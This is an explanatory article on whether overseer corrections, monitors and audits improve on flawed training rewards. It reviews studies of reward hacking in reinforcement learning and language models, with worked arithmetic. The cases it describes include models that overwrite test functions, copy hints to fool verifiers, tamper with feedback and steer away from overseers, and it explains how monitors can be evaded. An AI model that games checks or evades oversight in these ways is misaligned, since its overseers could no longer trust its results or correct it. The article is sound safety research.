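# When an overseer's corrections improve on an uncorrected training reward

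## What does it mean for an overseer's correction to improve on a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system, called the agent, observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the agent so that it takes actions with high rewards more often. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot arms and language models.

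The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and it seldom matches that exactly. Developers therefore often add an overseer, which is a person or another model that judges the agent's behaviour and can make corrections, meaning changes to the agent's reward, its action or the examples it trains on. But overseers also make mistakes, and many see less than the agent does, so a correction can leave the agent worse off than no correction would.

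### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard formalism. An agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state. Its rule for picking actions is called its policy. A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Training a language model mostly requires a simpler version. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the prompt serves as the state, the entire response counts as one action, and a single reward usually covers the whole response.

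The ground-truth reward is the score that would express exactly what the designers want. It is rarely available during training, so designers use a substitute, called a proxy reward. For instance, the engineers of a recommender system can't measure a viewer's well-being directly, so they count clicks or hours watched.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated settings, trained agents on them and scored the agents by the ground-truth reward. In one setting, the agent drove a car that had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, while larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the main road moving fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. Average speed and average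 commute time both rose. Behaviour that raises the proxy reward while the ground-truth reward falls is called reward hacking. Five of the nine proxies led to it and four did not, so an approximate reward does not always need repair.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally defined reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. For example, a robot might have to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner values the pair twice as much. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking, even though it leaves out the kitchen. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) adds that the proxy must have been reasonable to begin with, and that a definition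 should set a level of ground-truth reward below which a policy counts as hacking.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

People who cannot write down a reward can often say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model is a model that developers train on such judgments so that it can score new behaviour. The usual method rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into the probability of a preference:

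P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a labeler picks A is 50%. It rises to about 73% if A leads by one point and about 88% if A leads by two. To fit the reward model, the developers record many choices and adjust the model until its scores make those choices as likely as possible. If labelers picked A over B in 73 cases out of 100, the fitted lead is about one point.

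Only the difference in score between responses to the same prompt is meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes a proof that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences, and it warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

The fit also reproduces the labelers' mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 60 labelers in 100 prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, and more labels from the same people only make that estimate more precise. A reward model is in effect a stored version of an overseer's judgment. It is the proxy when a policy trains on it directly, and part of a correction when it adjusts some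 other reward.

### Where an overseer can step in

The most direct correction changes the reward. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) keep the designer's proxy reward and add a learned term, g. This term starts at zero, so the first round of training uses the proxy alone. The overseer then compares the resulting behaviour with that of a reference policy, a known way of behaving. The comparisons train g, and the cycle repeats.

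A monitor makes a cruder change. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let the model overwrite the function that ran the tests. Their monitor was either a second language model that read the response or a probe, a small classifier that reads the first model's internal activity. When the monitor flagged a response as a hack, the training code subtracted a penalty from that response's reward.

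An overseer can also override the agent's action. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games for about four and a half hours and replace each catastrophic move with a safe one. The agent received a penalty for proposing the catastrophic move. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over the blocking. Blocking can prevent even the first catastrophic move, which no change of reward can do, because an agent that learns from penalties alone must first make the mistake.

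*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that what a policy learns from being overruled depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action separately, converges on the policy that would be best if the overseer never intervened. Evolution strategies, which search directly for the policy that collects the most reward, can instead produce a policy that gets around the overseer, for example by steering towards situations where the overseer cannot intervene. Neither outcome is clearly better. If the reward is flawed and the override carries no penalty, a Q-learning agent will keep proposing the blocked action, so the correction ends when the overseer leaves.

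The remaining option is to drop the example. In the version that Wong and colleagues call screening, flagged responses add nothing to the reward signal the policy learns from. A penalty pushes the policy away from a hack, whereas dropping the example only stops the hack from being rewarded. The difference mattered even with perfect labels. When Wong and colleagues dropped every true hack, hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. Their labels counted a response as a hack only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data and earned full reward, so overwriting became more common.

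### The fair comparison

To find out whether a correction helps, an experimenter has to run the same training twice, once with the correction and once with the proxy reward alone, and score both results with the ground-truth reward. A run trained on the ground-truth reward itself gives the upper bound. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report their results on a scale where 0 is the return of the reference policy and 1 is the return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward. They can do this because they use simulated environments from earlier work by Pan and colleagues, each with a ground-truth reward that the experimenters can withhold from the agent. Their overseer was also simulated and drew its preferences, with some noise, from the same ground-truth reward, so it had a fuller view than most human overseers would.

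Saunders and colleagues included a run with no oversight, in which the agent caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With blocking, the agents caused none in Pong and Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. In another run, the researchers kept the penalty but removed the blocking. That agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the agent without oversight but never stopped causing them, so the experiment separates the effect of the penalty from that of the blocking.

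Plenty of good engineering work compares one kind of assistance with another, rather than with training on the uncorrected reward. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned overseer that takes control of a robot arm during training and hands it back as the policy improves. Across five tasks, the arm succeeded 89.67% of the time, against 83.67% for the best rival methods. All four methods in that comparison involve some assistance, so the six-point difference doesn't show how the arm would have done alone.

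Whether a correction counts as an improvement can also depend on the choice of ground truth. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and general quality. The reward was flawed because it gave the number of facts double weight. Before training, a reference text supported 23% of the model's claims. Training on the flawed reward cut this to 11%. The figure was 9% with a simple judge as monitor and 32% with a better-designed one, while training with equal weights instead reached 49%. The better judge therefore clearly improved truthfulness over the uncorrected reward. But the intended reward, the equally weighted sum of the three scores, was higher for the run without a monitor (1.46) than for the run with the better judge (1.25). Wong and colleagues still count the invented facts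 as hacking. That seems right for biographies, but it means that their intended reward was itself a proxy.

### Two gaps in information

Overseers and agents can each lack something the other has. The overseer may not see what the agent did, or may not know what the agent knows. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that placed itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp, and earned reward for a grasp that never happened. This is an example of partial observability, in which the evaluator has only some of the relevant facts.

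The agent may not know what the overseer wants. In the setting that Kaufmann and colleagues survey, the agent cannot see the true reward and learns about it only through the answers to its queries.

These gaps need different remedies. More comparisons give the agent more information about the overseer's wishes, but they don't help a labeler who is watching from the wrong camera angle and will keep approving the fake grasp. An agent that learns its goal from approval can't tell a mistaken approval from a correct one, so it learns the fake grasp as part of the goal. An overseer who knows the goal but not the facts may also make the opposite mistake and overrule an action that was right.

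### A penalty that works, and the same penalty failing

A small example shows how much a correction depends on the overseer's errors. Suppose a correct response earns a proxy reward of 0.8 and a hack earns 1.0. On the unaided signal the policy drifts towards the hack. Now add a monitor that subtracts a penalty c from every response it flags. It flags hacks at rate r and, by mistake, correct responses at rate f. On average a correct response is now worth 0.8 − cf and a hack 1.0 − cr. The correct response becomes the better choice only if

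c(r − f) > 0.2

| Penalty c | Hacks flagged, r | Correct responses flagged, f | Value of correct response | Value of hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The correction works when r is 0.7. If r falls to 0.4, the hack is again worth more than the correct response, although its lead shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. Raising the penalty c to 0.8 would fix this, making the correct response worth 0.72 and the hack 0.68. No penalty works in the last row, because the monitor flags correct responses more often than hacks. The hack's lead grows to 0.30, and raising c increases it further.

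If the flagged responses were dropped instead, the unflagged hacks would still earn 1.0, against 0.8 for the other response. In a choice between just these two responses, the policy would keep moving towards the hack, but more slowly.

Wong and colleagues provide a real example of the same calculation. In their programming task, a response received 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and lost 3.0 if a monitor flagged it as a hack. Without a monitor, a hack received 3.5, while an honest attempt averaged about 1.55 because the model solved only about 35% of the problems. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the hack's average fell to 0.8 and the honest attempt's to about 1.25, so the honest attempt scored higher. By the same arithmetic, a monitor that was right 70% of the time would leave the hack ahead, at 1.4 against 0.65. The gap that a correction has to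 close therefore depends on how hard the task is, as well as on the flaw in the reward.

These calculations treat r and f as fixed, which is reasonable if the monitor errs at random. But if its errors depend on some feature of the response, such as a block of explanation after the code, the policy can learn to add that feature, which lowers r during training.

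## Can a flawed reward reveal its own errors?

The overseers described so far all had knowledge that the proxy reward did not contain. The person watching the Atari games could see a catastrophe coming, and the monitors that Wong and colleagues used could read the model's code. Such knowledge takes a lot of work to obtain and is partly wrong. But without it, engineers generally can't find a reward's errors by studying the reward itself, for example by looking for scores that seem too good, unless they already know something about what the errors look like.

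### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, separate two rewards that ordinary reinforcement learning treats as one. Each state s has a true reward, which is the ground-truth reward, and an observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

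The true and observed rewards both lie between 0 and 1, and they are equal in an uncorrupted state. One example of corruption is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, where the observed reward is always 1, whatever the true reward. The same notation covers a bug in a scoring program or a supervisor the agent has deceived.

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment from the start. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

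The proof pairs each possible world with another that has the same observed rewards but the opposite true rewards. Suppose a robot can stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen, and it observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Those are the true rewards if its sensor works, but the true rewards are 0 and 1 if the sensor reverses them. The robot observes the same numbers in both cases, so it behaves the same way. If it spends a share w of its time in the shower, it earns w per step with a working sensor and 1 − w with a reversed one. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the two worlds the robot earns at most half of what it could have earned.

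A sensor that reverses everything is far-fetched, so Everitt and colleagues also studied much milder corruption. They let the agent reach any state and stay there, made high rewards plentiful, and allowed only two corrupt states. In the worst case, with 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent's regret was still 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. It has no data on which states are corrupt, so it picks the observed value that looks best given its prior beliefs, and that value may occur in a corrupt state.

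### Assumptions that supply the missing information

Errors can be detected if they follow a known pattern. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true reward changes gradually from state to state, while corruption produces spikes. Specifically, it assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states break this limit more than any uncorrupted state does. Its algorithm ranks the states by how badly they break the limit and discards them, starting with the worst, until no violations remain.

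The test of the detection algorithm used a small grid where the true reward was 10 at the goal and fell with distance. Two corner cells with a true reward of 6 gave an observed reward of 11, although the cells next to them gave 6 or 7. An agent trained on the observed reward went straight to a corner and collected a true return of 48. With the detection algorithm, the agent reached 64, the same as an agent trained on the true reward, although it needed about 1.8 times as many episodes. This result depended on the assumption that the true reward changes smoothly between neighboring cells. If a corner cell had contained something valuable, the algorithm would have treated it as corrupt too, and nothing in the observed reward shows whether the assumption holds.

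Everitt and colleagues also describe quantilisation, which limits the damage without finding the errors. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its regret is at most about 0.06 per step, a large improvement on 0.99. But this again depends on outside knowledge that corrupt states are rare and good ones common.

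### Decoupled feedback

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the shower's reward only while standing in the shower, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn the reward of one state while it is in another. For instance, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how good it is to stand in the shower.

Their smallest example has two states, each with a reward of 0 or 1, and at most one state is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. The true rewards could then be (0, 1), or (0, 0) if state 2 is corrupt, or (1, 1) if state 1 is. With decoupled feedback, in each state the agent receives a report of both states' rewards. If both reports are (0, 1), the agent knows these are the true rewards, because at least one report comes from a state that isn't corrupt.

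In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states. If q is 5, observations from eleven different states are enough, because at least six of them are correct and the agent can take a majority vote.

The vote fails without a limit on q because, as Everitt and colleagues concede, an agent could not tell a world without corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They point out that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than faulty judges. A sensor's error depends on where the agent is, but a labeler who favours confident answers does so everywhere, so a majority vote can't remove that error.

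In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into a training method for neural networks. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose that working deserves a rating of 1 and pressing a certain button deserves 0, but pressing it adds 10 to whatever rating comes next. Ordinary training would give pressing a score of 10 and working a score of 1. If the decoupled agent presses the button half the time, the button adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Working then scores 6 and pressing 5, so working correctly ranks higher.

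In a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering, standard algorithms learned to tamper with their feedback, but the decoupled agents did not. The guarantee requires that tampering add the same amount to the feedback whichever action the agent asks about, and that the overseer be able to rate actions accurately.

### Correct, hacked and rejected responses

Developers often train language models with a verifier, an automatic check that gives a reward of 1 to responses it accepts and 0 to the rest. A verifier can accept responses that don't do the intended task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. If the verifier checks only the labels, a response can pass by listing each example's label without stating any rule. In controlled experiments, training on such a verifier led models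 to take this shortcut.

An accepted error is a response that the verifier rewards even though it fails the intended task. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call this a hack and analyse what happens to hacks during training. They assume that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response. Every response is therefore correct and accepted, wrong and accepted (a hack), or wrong and rejected.

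The policy gives a correct response with probability p_G and a hacked one with probability p_H. The acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share of accepted responses is q = p_H / p. The average reward equals p, so it is the same for a policy with 60% correct and 10% hacked responses as for one with 10% correct and 60% hacked.

Moya and colleagues model training as gradient flow, in which the policy's parameters move continuously in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Acceptance therefore never falls, but correctness can. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share of accepted responses rises from 30% to 50%, correct responses drop from 42% to 35%. If the hacked share had risen only to 35%, correct responses would have increased to 45.5%. Correctness can therefore improve for a while even as the hacked share grows. Reward hacking begins once the shift towards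 hacks removes more correct responses than the rise in acceptance adds.

### When the hacked share grows

Let s_G, s_H and s_N stand for the directions in which a change of parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of the correct, hacked and rejected groups. Moya and colleagues prove that the hacked share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

They call the product on the left leakage. The direction s_G − s_N favours correct responses over rejected ones. Leakage is positive if moving the policy in that direction also favours hacks over correct responses. For instance, learning to produce the expected final line might help a copied answer more than a worked-out one. Leakage is negative if learning what separates correct from rejected responses moves the policy away from hacks.

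The term with q is the hack bias, which is never negative. The verifier also rewards hacks, so they pull on the parameters in proportion to their share of accepted responses. If the directions stay the same, the pull grows with that share.

Moya and colleagues calculated both terms exactly in a simulated task with eight prompts and 48 possible responses to each. Leakage started at −1 and hack bias started at four times the hacked share, so the tipping point was a hacked share of 25%.

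| Hacked share at the start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correct responses during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | increased |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | increased, then decreased |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | decreased |

Acceptance rose in all three cases. The directions change as the policy changes, so the condition describes only a single moment and can't predict a whole run from its starting point. Evaluating it also requires knowing which accepted responses are hacks.

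### Why the training record looks the same either way

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that rounds numbers to the nearest integer, and two possible responses pass the tests, which contain no halves. Response A rounds 2.5 up to 3, while Response B rounds it to 2, the nearest even number. B is a hack if the designers want halves rounded up, but there are no hacks if they are happy with either function.

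If the training run starts with the same initial model and the same random numbers under both suppositions, the model samples the same response, the verifier runs the same tests and returns the same reward, and training makes the same update. Every later step is also the same, because no step depends on what the designers want. The complete record of responses, rewards, gradients and parameter values is therefore identical whether or not hacks exist.

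Three limits follow, which Moya and colleagues prove for any method that uses only this record.

No method can guarantee to discover whether hacks exist. The record can be the same with or without them, so an alarm computed from it will either sound in both cases, which is a false alarm if there are no hacks, or stay silent in both, which misses any hacks that exist. Adding randomness doesn't help, because an alarm that sounds 90% of the time when there are hacks also sounds 90% of the time when there are none.

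The limit on identification applies even to someone who knows that hacks exist. Suppose exactly one of A and B is right. The record is the same in either case, so any prediction about B is wrong in one of them. A method that guesses at random is wrong at least half the time in one of the cases.

Moya and colleagues define selective control as making hacks less likely without making correct responses less likely. The limit on selective control concerns training itself. An update that shifts probability from response B to response A achieves selective control if A is correct, but if B is correct, the same update makes the correct response less likely and the hack more likely. Since the training run follows the same path in both cases, no rule based on the record can guarantee selective control.

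These limits apply to guarantees, so a monitor can still work well on a particular task. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of what the task requires can rule out some of the possibilities on which the proofs depend. For example, a reviewer who knows that the designers round halves up can reject B after reading the code. A language model used as a monitor has similar knowledge from its own training, such as what a rigged test usually looks like. Helff and colleagues eliminated the shortcut in their experiments with a stricter verifier, which also required an answer to remain correct on a logically equivalent version of the task. They could design this check because they knew that a real rule would pass it and a list of labels would not.

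### Why regularisation does not escape the limits

Developers often limit reward hacking with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy's KL divergence from the reference is K, its probability of hacking can differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points at K = 0.02. The bound is useful if the reference policy rarely hacks.

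But the penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, without indicating which direction is better. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, and the current policy gives A 80% of the time. If A is right, pulling the policy back towards the reference makes errors more common.

The same problem affects gradient regularisation, which penalises a policy if small changes in its parameters would change the reward sharply. Moya and colleagues applied it in their simulated task and scored each run twice, with the labels "correct" and "hacked" swapped the second time. Without the penalty, training was selective at every recorded moment under the original labels and never under the swapped ones. With the strongest penalty, it was never selective under the original labels and was selective less than a quarter of the time under the swapped ones. Tuning the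 penalty changed which labelling benefited, and no one can tell from the reward which labelling is true.

### Correcting the reward with audits

The missing information has to come from someone who can judge correctness. Preference comparisons can provide it, and so can audits, which determine whether a particular accepted response is correct. The obvious way to use audits is to change the parameters to make the discovered hacks less likely, but this can also make correct responses less likely because all responses depend on the same parameters.

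Moya and colleagues therefore propose projected audit correction. It takes the direction that reduces hacks and removes the part that would speed up or slow down the growth of acceptance. Acceptance is the sum of correct and hacked responses, so whatever the remaining correction takes from the hacks, it adds to the correct responses. In symbols, the correction is

u = −λP∇p_H

where ∇p_H is the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest, P removes the part of it that lies along the reward gradient, and λ sets the strength.

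A made-up policy with two parameters shows the effect. Its reward gradient is (1, 0) and its hack gradient is (0.3, 0.4), so the gradient for correct responses is the difference, (0.7, −0.4). The table gives the rate at which each update changes the three probabilities.

| Update | Accepted | Hacked | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier reward alone | +1.00 | +0.30 | +0.70 |
| Unprojected correction alone, λ = 1 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
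| Projected correction alone, λ = 1 | 0.00 | −0.16 | +0.16 |
| Verifier reward plus projected correction, λ = 2 | +1.00 | −0.02 | +1.02 |

The correction also has to be strong enough. Here the verifier reward raises the probability of a hack, p_H, at a rate of 0.30, and each unit of λ lowers that rate by 0.16, so hacks become rarer only if λ exceeds about 1.9. Moya and colleagues prove the general version of this condition, which is that control is selective whenever λ‖P∇p_H‖² is larger than the rate at which the verifier reward alone raises p_H.

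The theorem also limits the hacked share over a period of training:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

D is the maximum pressure towards hacks from the verifier reward, and κ measures how effective the correction is. The initial hacked share fades, but constant pressure can sustain a hacked share of up to D/(4λκ). If D is 1 and λκ is 5, this upper limit is 5%, and doubling λ halves it.

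The theorem has three stated assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The probabilities of the groups change smoothly with the parameters, and correct and hacked responses both keep some probability.
- **Coverage.** The audits cover every hack that the policy might produce during the period.
- **Strength.** The part of the hack gradient that survives the projection stays large enough relative to the hacked share. If hacks and acceptance increase in exactly the same direction, the projection leaves nothing to correct with. The bound on q(t) needs this assumption, but the condition for selective control at a given moment does not.

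It also keeps the assumptions of the earlier analysis, including exact gradient flow and a fixed verifier that never rejects a correct response, and it requires truthful audits.

### A test on a language model

Real training uses sampled responses and finite steps, so Moya and colleagues also tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing them, such as 1 → 21 and 2 → 12. With that rule, 121122 becomes 211221211212. The verifier checked only the last two digits of the answer. Every prompt also included a hint with the correct last two digits but at least one error in the other ten, so a model that copied the hint passed the verifier with a wrong answer.

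The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. For the corrected runs, they audited each accepted response with a probability of 100%, 50% or 25%. The results on new prompts, averaged over five runs for each kind of training, were:

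| Training | Accepted responses audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Unaided signal | none | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction | all | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

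The runs differ only in the correction, which has a very large effect. The acceptance rate does not show this effect, so anyone watching only the verifier's reward would have judged the uncorrected model to be as good as the corrected ones.

The table also shows that the audits mattered more than the projection. The model ended slightly more accurate without projection. Projection did help early in training. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of responses on a separate set of prompts were correct with projection and 65.6% without it, but the unprojected runs later caught up.

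### When the assumptions fail

In the test with a quarter of responses audited, the researchers chose the responses at random, so every hack had some chance of an audit. They gave each discovered hack four times the weight to make up for those they missed. On average, this gives the same correction as full auditing, so the test doesn't show that coverage hardly matters. At an audit rate of 1%, the weight would be 100, and a single discovered hack could dominate an update.

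Coverage fails more seriously when some kinds of hack are never audited. Moya and colleagues show that the correction still works if the direction that reduces the audited hacks also reduces the others. In their simulated tasks, they fixed in advance which responses could be audited. More hacks remained when these responses covered less of the hacked group, and hacks stayed common at low coverage when the policy was a small neural network.

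Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied limited auditing in larger models. One experiment used the programming task of Wong and colleagues and started from a model that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses. As before, an undetected hack received a reward of 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5, but a hack exposed by an audit now received −2.5. When a random third of the passing responses were audited, 46% to 56% of responses were hacks by the end, about the same as with no audits (53%). The audits had little effect because a hack still received about 1.5 on average, three times as much as an honest failure. Li and colleagues had not increased the penalty to make up for the missed hacks.

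They had much more success when they chose the audits carefully. GRPO reinforces a response more strongly when fewer others in its group pass, so they audited the groups with the fewest passing responses first. Hacking fell to nearly zero within about ten steps, with about half as many audits. When they audited only a tenth of passing responses, hacking persisted at 40% to 45%.

Even full and truthful auditing did not always eliminate hacks. When Li and colleagues audited every passing response but gave exposed hacks the same score as an honest failure, 0.5, between 1% and 21% of responses were still hacks at the end of three runs. If all the passing responses in a group are hacks, this correction gives every response the same score, so GRPO does not train the model away from the hacks. Scoring exposed hacks at −2.5 ranks them below honest failures, and this removed the hacks.

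Li and colleagues also tried projected audit correction on a different programming task. They trained all of the model's parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small set of added ones, and the original method ruined the policy within one step. Li and colleagues then switched to an adapted version, which the original guarantees do not cover. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what information a correction needs than to whether a particular training run will succeed.

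The assumption that the verifier never rejects a correct response fails when, for example, it rejects a right answer because the format is unexpected. Moya and colleagues concede that their correction can then lower the total share of correct responses even as it reduces hacks. Suppose correct responses that the verifier accepts rise from 40% to 45% of all responses, while correct responses that it rejects fall from 20% to 10%. The total share of correct responses falls from 60% to 55%. The audits can't reveal this loss, because they only examine accepted responses.

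Truthful audits were easy in the digit task, where a short program can compute the right answer. In other tasks the auditor may be a person or a larger test suite, which both make errors. If the errors are random and their rates are known, training can allow for them. A consistent blind spot is worse. If, for example, the auditor approves every function that rounds halves to the nearest even number, response B passes both the verifier and the audit, and the record is again the same whether B is right or wrong. Moya and colleagues leave imperfect audits to future work. Li and colleagues, who also treated their audits as reliable, warn that an auditor with blind spots would push the policy towards them.

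## Do learned corrections beat the reward they correct?

An audit corrects one response at a time, but developers can also train a model on an overseer's judgments and use it to adjust every later reward, including rewards for behaviour that no one has judged. When the judgments were roughly truthful, agents trained with such a correction mostly outperformed agents trained on the original reward. But the results depend heavily on how developers combine the correction with that reward, and in one case adding two useful signals achieved almost nothing.

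### What an added term can change

The simplest correction is a number added to the proxy reward. Some additions can never change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied additions of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. This is called potential-based shaping. For example, if Φ is higher near a robot's goal, the robot earns a bonus for approaching the goal and pays it back if it retreats.

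Along a trajectory, the first addition is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and later terms cancel in the same way, so only −Φ(s₀) remains if the potential is zero at the end. This amount depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's return equally and doesn't change how the policies rank.

Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that, without discounting, potential-based shaping gives a robot no net reward for walking in a circle. If the designer rewarded steps towards the goal without penalizing steps away from it, the robot could collect bonuses forever by walking back and forth. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that lack the potential-based form. They also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022)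 extends this result to designers who have certain kinds of knowledge about how the environment works.

A correction that always preserves the proxy reward's best policy can't help when that policy is the wrong one. Suppose a proxy gives a robot a return of 10 for crossing a flower bed and 8 for taking the garden path, which is the route the designer wants. Potential-based shaping adds the same amount to both returns, so the flower bed stays 2 ahead and the robot still learns the wrong route, though it may learn it faster. An unrestricted additive term can subtract 5 from the flower bed's return and reverse the order. The same freedom would let a mistaken overseer subtract 5 from the path's return when the proxy had ranked the routes correctly.

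### Penalties and residuals

*Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) tested an early method of this kind, ITERS, on three small tasks. In one of them, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost a point for each step forward, but lost nothing for turning. It learned to keep turning on the spot. A simulated user then marked stretches of four consecutive turns as unwanted. A neural network learned to predict how often the user had marked similar behaviour, and the training code turned this prediction into a penalty with strength λ.

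The robot then learned to reach the goal as well as one trained on the ground-truth reward. This took three marked examples on average, partly because the user also identified the turns as the problem, which let the software generate thousands of variations. In a driving task, where the user objected to frequent lane changes, the method needed about 123 examples.

The results depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. On the grid, λ = 0.1 worked best. Values of 0.05 and below were too weak to finish the repair within 50 rounds, and 0.2 was slower than 0.1, perhaps because it penalised good actions too. In the driving task, 0.5 and 1 were too weak, but 2 worked. The researchers tried these values by hand and compared the results with those of agents trained on the ground-truth reward, which designers usually don't have.

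Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, used preference comparisons instead of marked mistakes. They started with a prior reward, such as a hand-written formula or code from a language model, and trained a network to predict the residual, the amount to add to it. On eight simulated robot tasks, this learned faster than PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from preferences without any prior. In a button-pressing task, residual learning reached 100% success, while fine-tuning the prior reward stalled at 20%. The main comparison, with PEBBLE, shows that a prior reward reduces the number of preference labels needed, but not how much the labels improve on the prior reward alone.

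The residual lies between −1 and 1, while Cao and colleagues rescale the prior reward to have a standard deviation of 1. This keeps training stable but limits how much the residual can correct. If a hack has a rescaled reward of 3 and a good action has 0, the largest possible correction changes them to 2 and 1, so the hack still has the higher reward.

### Lowering rewards that are too generous

Preference-Based Reward Repair, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, also adds a learned term, g, to the proxy. Unlike residual reward modelling, it always has the overseer compare a trajectory from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It also trains g with a different loss:

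L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

- **L_pref** is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. It is high when the corrected reward disagrees with the overseer's choices.
- **L⁺** applies to pairs that the original proxy ranks correctly. It is the average of g² over both trajectories, so it discourages any correction there.
- **L⁻** applies to pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly. It includes g² for the preferred trajectory only, which makes it cheaper to lower the score of the other trajectory than to raise the score of the preferred one.

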